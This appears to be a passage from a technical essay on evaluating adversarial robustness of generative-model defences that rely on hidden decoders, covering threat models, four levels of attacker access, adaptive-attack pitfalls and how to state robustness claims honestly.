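- A watermark. Here this is a mark in a classifier, not in an image. Alice trains an accurate classifier, gives it to Bob, and sends him inputs that he will often get wrong. Bob can't tell these from ordinary data or repair the errors, although someone with enough resources to train a classifier from scratch could answer correctly.
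- A defence. Bob trains an accurate classifier and gives it to Alice, who sends inputs meant to fool it. Either the classifier gets most of them right or Bob detects the attack.
- A transferable attack. Alice never sees Bob's classifier. She sends inputs that look like ordinary data, and any classifier he could train with the same resources makes too many errors on them.

The proof uses a game between a player who plants watermarks and one who tries to remove them, both playing as well as their resources allow. If the remover does well enough, Bob can use it as a defence by running it on incoming inputs and flagging an attack if the remover detects one or if its answers often differ from the classifier's. If the remover does badly, the planted inputs fool it. Those inputs are a watermark if someone who trains from scratch can answer them correctly, and a transferable attack if nobody with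 the same resources can.

If learning the task takes a computation of size S, the theorem's defence uses about S and holds against attackers limited to roughly the square root of S. Głuch and colleagues suggest as a rule of thumb that a defender needs about the square of the attacker's computation.

If a task admits this kind of defence, the defender doesn't need to hide the classifier, because the definition already assumes Alice has it. If a task admits a transferable attack, hiding the classifier doesn't stop her. But hiding a decoder may still be useful in some cases. The theorem doesn't establish which of the three exists for recognising photographs, or how to build a practical defence if one exists. It also allows the attacker to send any inputs that look like ordinary data, whereas the attacks on VAEs make small changes to a given image.

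Transferable attacks may not exist for everyday tasks. Głuch and colleagues construct one using encryption, and prove that any task with such an attack must be computationally complex. They also prove that sufficiently simple tasks, meaning those with bounded VC dimension (a measure of complexity), have a defence even against attackers with unlimited computing power.

### Delay and security

A hidden component provides security if an attacker who has everything else would still have to solve a problem that experts believe is infeasible. Of the hidden components considered so far, the signing key in Fairoze and colleagues' watermark scheme comes closest to meeting this standard, although an attacker may still get around the signature by fooling the embedding model.

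Hiding a component only delays an attacker who can make up for it with more work. Withholding a decoder from someone who has the encoder delays them for as long as it takes to collect images and train a substitute. Hiding the type of defence can delay them longer, but only until they find out or prepare for several types at once. Fresh random numbers slow down every attack without ruling any out. LINAC's seed is harder to classify because attackers without it have had only partial success, but nobody has shown that they must fail.

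Delay can be enough if the owner replaces the hidden part before the attacker catches up. Versioning allows this for a while because each new version has different weaknesses. Hiding a decoder delays the attacker only once, because a new decoder for the same public encoder doesn't have different weaknesses.

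## How to state a robustness claim that depends on hidden parts

A decoder-based defence's accuracy under attack depends on the attacker, so the figure means little unless the evaluator also states what the attacker had, knew and could do. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) call these assumptions a threat model and divide them into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. They argue that a robustness claim without a threat model is either impossible or trivially easy to refute.

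Official terminology is now similar. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sets out a common language meant to inform later standards and practice guides. It covers attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge, but a defence with hidden parts needs more detail under those headings. The table applies a longer list to the HMC defence on MNIST.

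| What to state | What Kuzina and colleagues' main tests assume |
| --- | --- |
| Goal | Change the code as much as possible, or change the predicted class |
| Attack radius | 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Parts the attacker has | Encoder and, for the second goal, classifier |
| Knowledge of the defence | None |
| Queries to the defended system | None |
| Computation | 50 gradient steps from each of 10 random starts |
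| Metric | Similarity of reconstructions, or share of attacks that fail to change the class |

Athalye and colleagues add that a claim is testable only if the designer specifies the defence completely. Kuzina and colleagues do this well. They list the number and size of the HMC steps for each dataset, and the rule for enlarging the steps when the program accepts more than 90% of moves. An attacker can therefore copy everything except the decoder's weights.

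Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to cap an attacker at a few thousand steps, since making an attack take ten seconds instead of one doesn't make a defence more robust. At the speeds Kuzina and colleagues measured, an attack with 1,000 gradient steps and 20 runs of the defence per step would take about 17 minutes per MNIST image, not counting the backward passes. With NVAE and 1,000 HMC steps, it would take about two weeks per face image. An evaluator who can't run an attack that long should report that the test wasn't feasible, since a patient attacker may still run it on one valuable image.

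The metric also needs an exact definition. Kuzina and colleagues don't make clear whether their accuracy is a share of attacks or of images. If it is a share of attacks, the share of images that survived all ten attacks may be well below the reported 0.25.

Carlini and colleagues recommend scoring each image by the most successful attack on it:

accuracy = average over images of ( minimum over attacks of c )

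where c is 1 if the system still answers correctly and 0 if not. Suppose one attack fools images 1 to 3 out of ten and another fools images 3 to 6. Separately, the attacks leave accuracies of 70% and 60%. But an attacker who tries both fools six images, so the accuracy to report is 40%.

### Four levels of access

Evaluators should report a decoder-based defence's accuracy at four levels of attacker access. An attacker at each level can also use every attack from the levels above it in the table.

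| Attacker | What he has | Attack to run |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | Encoder, and classifier if there is one | Gradient attack that ignores the defence |
| Aware, with a substitute | The same, plus a description of the defence and suitable images | Attack on a copy of the defence with substitute decoders, then transfer to the real system |
| Aware, with queries | The same, plus answers from the defended system | Attacks that use only scores or labels, starting from the best transferred images |
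| Fully informed | All weights | Gradient attack through the whole defence, averaged over its randomness |

Withstanding an attacker who is unaware of the defence shows very little about robustness, though a defence that fails this test is useless. Carlini and colleagues call passing it an "absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying such an attacker. Carlini and Wagner tested one in 2017 only to show that it could defeat some defences, and they regret not saying so explicitly.

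To test against an attacker with a substitute decoder, the owner can attack the defence himself, using the method Carlini and Wagner used against MagNet. Ideally, he trains some substitute decoders on his own training images and others on images an outsider could collect. Carlini and colleagues recommend making the substitute as similar as possible to the target, and also trying an undefended model and an adversarially trained one.

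Queries let the attacker improve these images on the real system. The evaluator should report accuracy at several query counts, because these attacks often need more than 100,000 queries. When Carlini and colleagues wrote their guidelines, such attacks did badly against randomised models, so high accuracy at this level may reflect only the noise of the HMC chain. Athalye and colleagues think any convincing threat model should let the attacker query the system and know the architecture and training algorithm. By that standard, results for unaware attackers and for attackers with only a substitute can't support a robustness claim by themselves.

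Against a fully informed attacker, the evaluator should compute gradients through the real decoder at every step of the chain. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers first. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. Once it works, the evaluator can restore the randomness and see how much accuracy recovers. The evaluator should also check that doubling the number of attack steps doesn't help the attacker, and that accuracy falls to chance at a large enough radius, such as 0.5, where an attacker can turn any image solid grey.

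### How attacks with full access go wrong

Non-generative defences have also been tested with weak attacks, even when the attacker had full access. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) re-examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, nearly all of which had come with adaptive attacks, and found stronger attacks on all thirteen using only well-known techniques. Two of these cases are relevant to the HMC defence.

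ME-Net hides random pixels of an image and fills them in again before classification. In its original evaluation, a BPDA attack left 35% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 8/255. When Tramèr and colleagues averaged each gradient over 40 random choices of hidden pixels, accuracy fell to 15%. An evaluator who draws only one chain per gradient step could overestimate the HMC defence's robustness in the same way.

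The second case involved a poor choice of loss function. A defence from 2020 used a separate detector for each class and rejected an image if the detector for the predicted class gave it a low score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest detector score among the wrong classes, even if the classifier predicted a different class. Tramèr and colleagues chose a target class, made the classifier predict it, and then raised only that class's detector score. The defence's accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

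"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" concludes that a higher loss should always mean a more successful attack, and that nobody can automate the design of adaptive attacks. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defence can pass every item on their checklist and still be completely ineffective. A white-box result is therefore an upper limit on robustness, set by the best attack anyone has tried.

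### Why the white-box figure comes first

The main result should be the accuracy against a fully informed attacker, because it doesn't depend on who has a copy of the decoder, which the owner can't observe, and it still applies after a leak. It also covers weaker attackers, as Carlini and colleagues point out, whereas robustness to weaker attackers doesn't imply robustness to a fully informed one.

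The other three figures show how much of the protection comes from secrecy. For example, if accuracy is 60% against an attacker with a substitute decoder and 20% against a fully informed one, hiding the real decoder adds at most 40 percentage points, and less if a better substitute exists. Accuracy should never rise as the attacker gets more access. If it does, the attack with more access is flawed, and the lower figure applies to both attackers.

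### The claim for the HMC defence, rewritten

For MNIST at radius 0.1, the published evidence looks like this:

| Attacker | Similarity of reconstructions | Classification accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unaware | 0.88 | 0.25 |
| Aware, with a substitute decoder | not measured | not measured |
| Aware, with queries | not measured | not measured |
| Fully informed | plotted, but no figure given | not measured |

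The plotted result comes from the extra test in which Kuzina and colleagues let the attacker use the defence. He runs the sampling on both the clean and the altered image, and looks for the change e that moves the resulting codes furthest apart:

maximise ‖ z_T(x + e) − z_T(x) ‖²

where z_T is the code after sampling. They tried radii from 0 to 1. The reconstructions of the clean and altered images stayed about as similar as the images themselves, so the attack did no extra damage. At small radii the altered image looked almost the same as the original. At large radii the attacker redrew the digit, turning a 4 into a 0 or a 9.

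This is some evidence for the defence. The redrawn digits suggest that the gradients were useful, since a broken attack would more likely have produced noise. But the test had the weaknesses that Tramèr and colleagues found elsewhere. Kuzina and colleagues explain that the attacker runs a new chain after each update, and that the chain may follow a different path each time, which makes the change harder to learn. They don't mention the usual remedy of averaging over several chains. The loss is also a poor match for the goal, because two codes can be far apart and still decode to similar pictures. A better test would maximise the difference between the reconstructions or, for classification, the classifier's error.

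An accurate summary of the evidence on MNIST would be:

> Against an attacker who has the encoder, and the classifier where relevant, but ignores the defence, the HMC defence raises the similarity of reconstructions from 0.70 to 0.88 and classification accuracy from 0.08 to 0.25 at radius 0.1. One attack that used the decoder did little damage to reconstructions, but that attack may have been weak. Nobody has published the defence's classification accuracy against an attacker who accounts for its sampling.

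Anyone can download NVAE's decoder, so only the fully informed attacker matters in practice. But for faces, Kuzina and colleagues report results only for an attacker who ignores the defence.

### What an average hides

An owner might want to combine the figures for a hidden and a leaked decoder into one. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that a defence has 0.90 accuracy under attack while its decoder is hidden and 0.10 once attackers have it, and that the chance of exposure is 25%. The expected accuracy is

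0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.70

The sum is correct, but the system never has an accuracy of 0.70. If attacks succeeded independently 30% of the time, a million attacked images would produce close to 300,000 errors. In this example, they produce about 100,000 errors if the decoder stays hidden and about 900,000 if it leaks. The expected number is the same, but a leak exposes every user of the decoder at once, so the owner can't count on good results for some users to offset bad results for others.

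The calculation also assumes that attackers are equally active before and after a leak. In reality, an attacker can wait until he has the decoder. If exposure leads to ten times as many attacks, the expected share of attacked images that the system classifies correctly is

( 0.75 × 0.90 + 0.25 × 10 × 0.10 ) / ( 0.75 + 0.25 × 10 ) = 0.28

Against an attacker who strikes only after a leak, accuracy is 0.10.

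The chance of exposure also grows over time. If it is 25% a year, the chance of at least one leak within three years is 58%, and the expected accuracy by then is 0.44, even if the number of attacks doesn't change. Nobody has measured how often decoders leak, so the 25% would be a guess.

Averages are more useful when attackers differ and don't all know the best method. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) want detectors to do well both on average and in the worst case, because real users disguise harmful posts in many ways. They describe detectors that might reach 90% accuracy against some attacks and only 10% against others. The average predicts how many posts will get through if users choose their methods more or less at random, but it stops being a good guide once word spreads about which method works. An owner can use expected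 accuracy for budgeting, but should publish the separate figures and the assumed chance of a leak next to it.

### Inferring what the attacker knows

Could the owner estimate the attacker's knowledge instead of guessing it? Choi, Ma and Alfeld (2026), in *SHERLOC*, propose treating his knowledge K, capabilities C and objective O as unknown and inferring them from the attacks he makes. For each candidate attacker, their program works out the best change to each clean input, then chooses the candidate whose changes are closest to the observed ones:

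minimise the sum over inputs of ‖ observed change − best change for (K, C, O) ‖

Defences built around the inferred attacker improved robustness by about 90–100% as much as defences built with exact knowledge of the attacker would have. The tests covered only linear, logistic and polynomial models. The method requires the defender to know the general form of the attacker's model and to have the clean version of each attacked input.

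A defender can predict an attacker's behaviour without knowing what the attacker has. For linear models, Choi and colleagues prove that many different attackers would make the same attack. Even if the defender knows two of K, C and O, some value of the third will explain any single attack. In their tests on synthetic data, the program reproduced attacks on linear models almost perfectly but recovered the attacker's knowledge poorly, scoring between 0.02 and 0.40 on a scale where 0 means no better than the initial guess and 1 means as good as knowing the truth.

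An owner may not be able to tell from an attack whether a decoder has leaked. In the linear VAE used earlier, an attacker produces the same altered image with either the encoder or the decoder, so the owner can't use the image to work out which network the attacker had. With real networks the attacks might differ, but a good substitute decoder would make them hard to tell apart.

Inference from past attacks also comes too late to support a claim made before deployment. Even after deployment, the attackers seen so far may not include one who is waiting for a leak. Choi and colleagues' method could help an owner respond to attacks, but it doesn't replace testing at all four levels.

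### Is white-box testing too harsh?

Some designers, including Guo and colleagues, consider a fully informed attacker unrealistic. A company that keeps its decoder on a well-guarded server might see little reason to judge its product by an attack that may never happen.

One reason to test a defence with white-box attacks is that they find rare failures efficiently. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas someone who can see inside the system can search for it directly. Finding the fault is useful even if no real attacker has the same access.

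But the objection is partly right. Carlini and colleagues accept that a spam filter whose model attackers can't access should be tested differently from a self-driving car's vision system, which needs a worst-case test. They also expect critics to judge a defence by its stated threat model. If a designer claims robustness only against attackers without the decoder, an attack that uses the decoder is worth publishing but doesn't refute the claim.

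A restricted claim is legitimate if the designer states the restriction wherever the result appears, justifies it for a particular product, and tests it with a substitute decoder. Saying that the decoder is "not necessarily available" doesn't justify the restriction. Carlini and colleagues expect a secret to be both easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries. A decoder may fail the second condition too if the system returns reconstructions.

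A company that classifies images on its own server could make such a claim in this form, with measured values in place of the letters:

> Our strongest attack with access to all weights reduces accuracy to A at radius 0.1. While the decoder remains private, accuracy is B against attackers who have the public encoder, know the defence, train their own decoders on public images and make up to 100,000 queries per image. We store the decoder on two servers and return only labels. We will withdraw B if the decoder leaks or if an attack using a better substitute decoder lowers accuracy below B.
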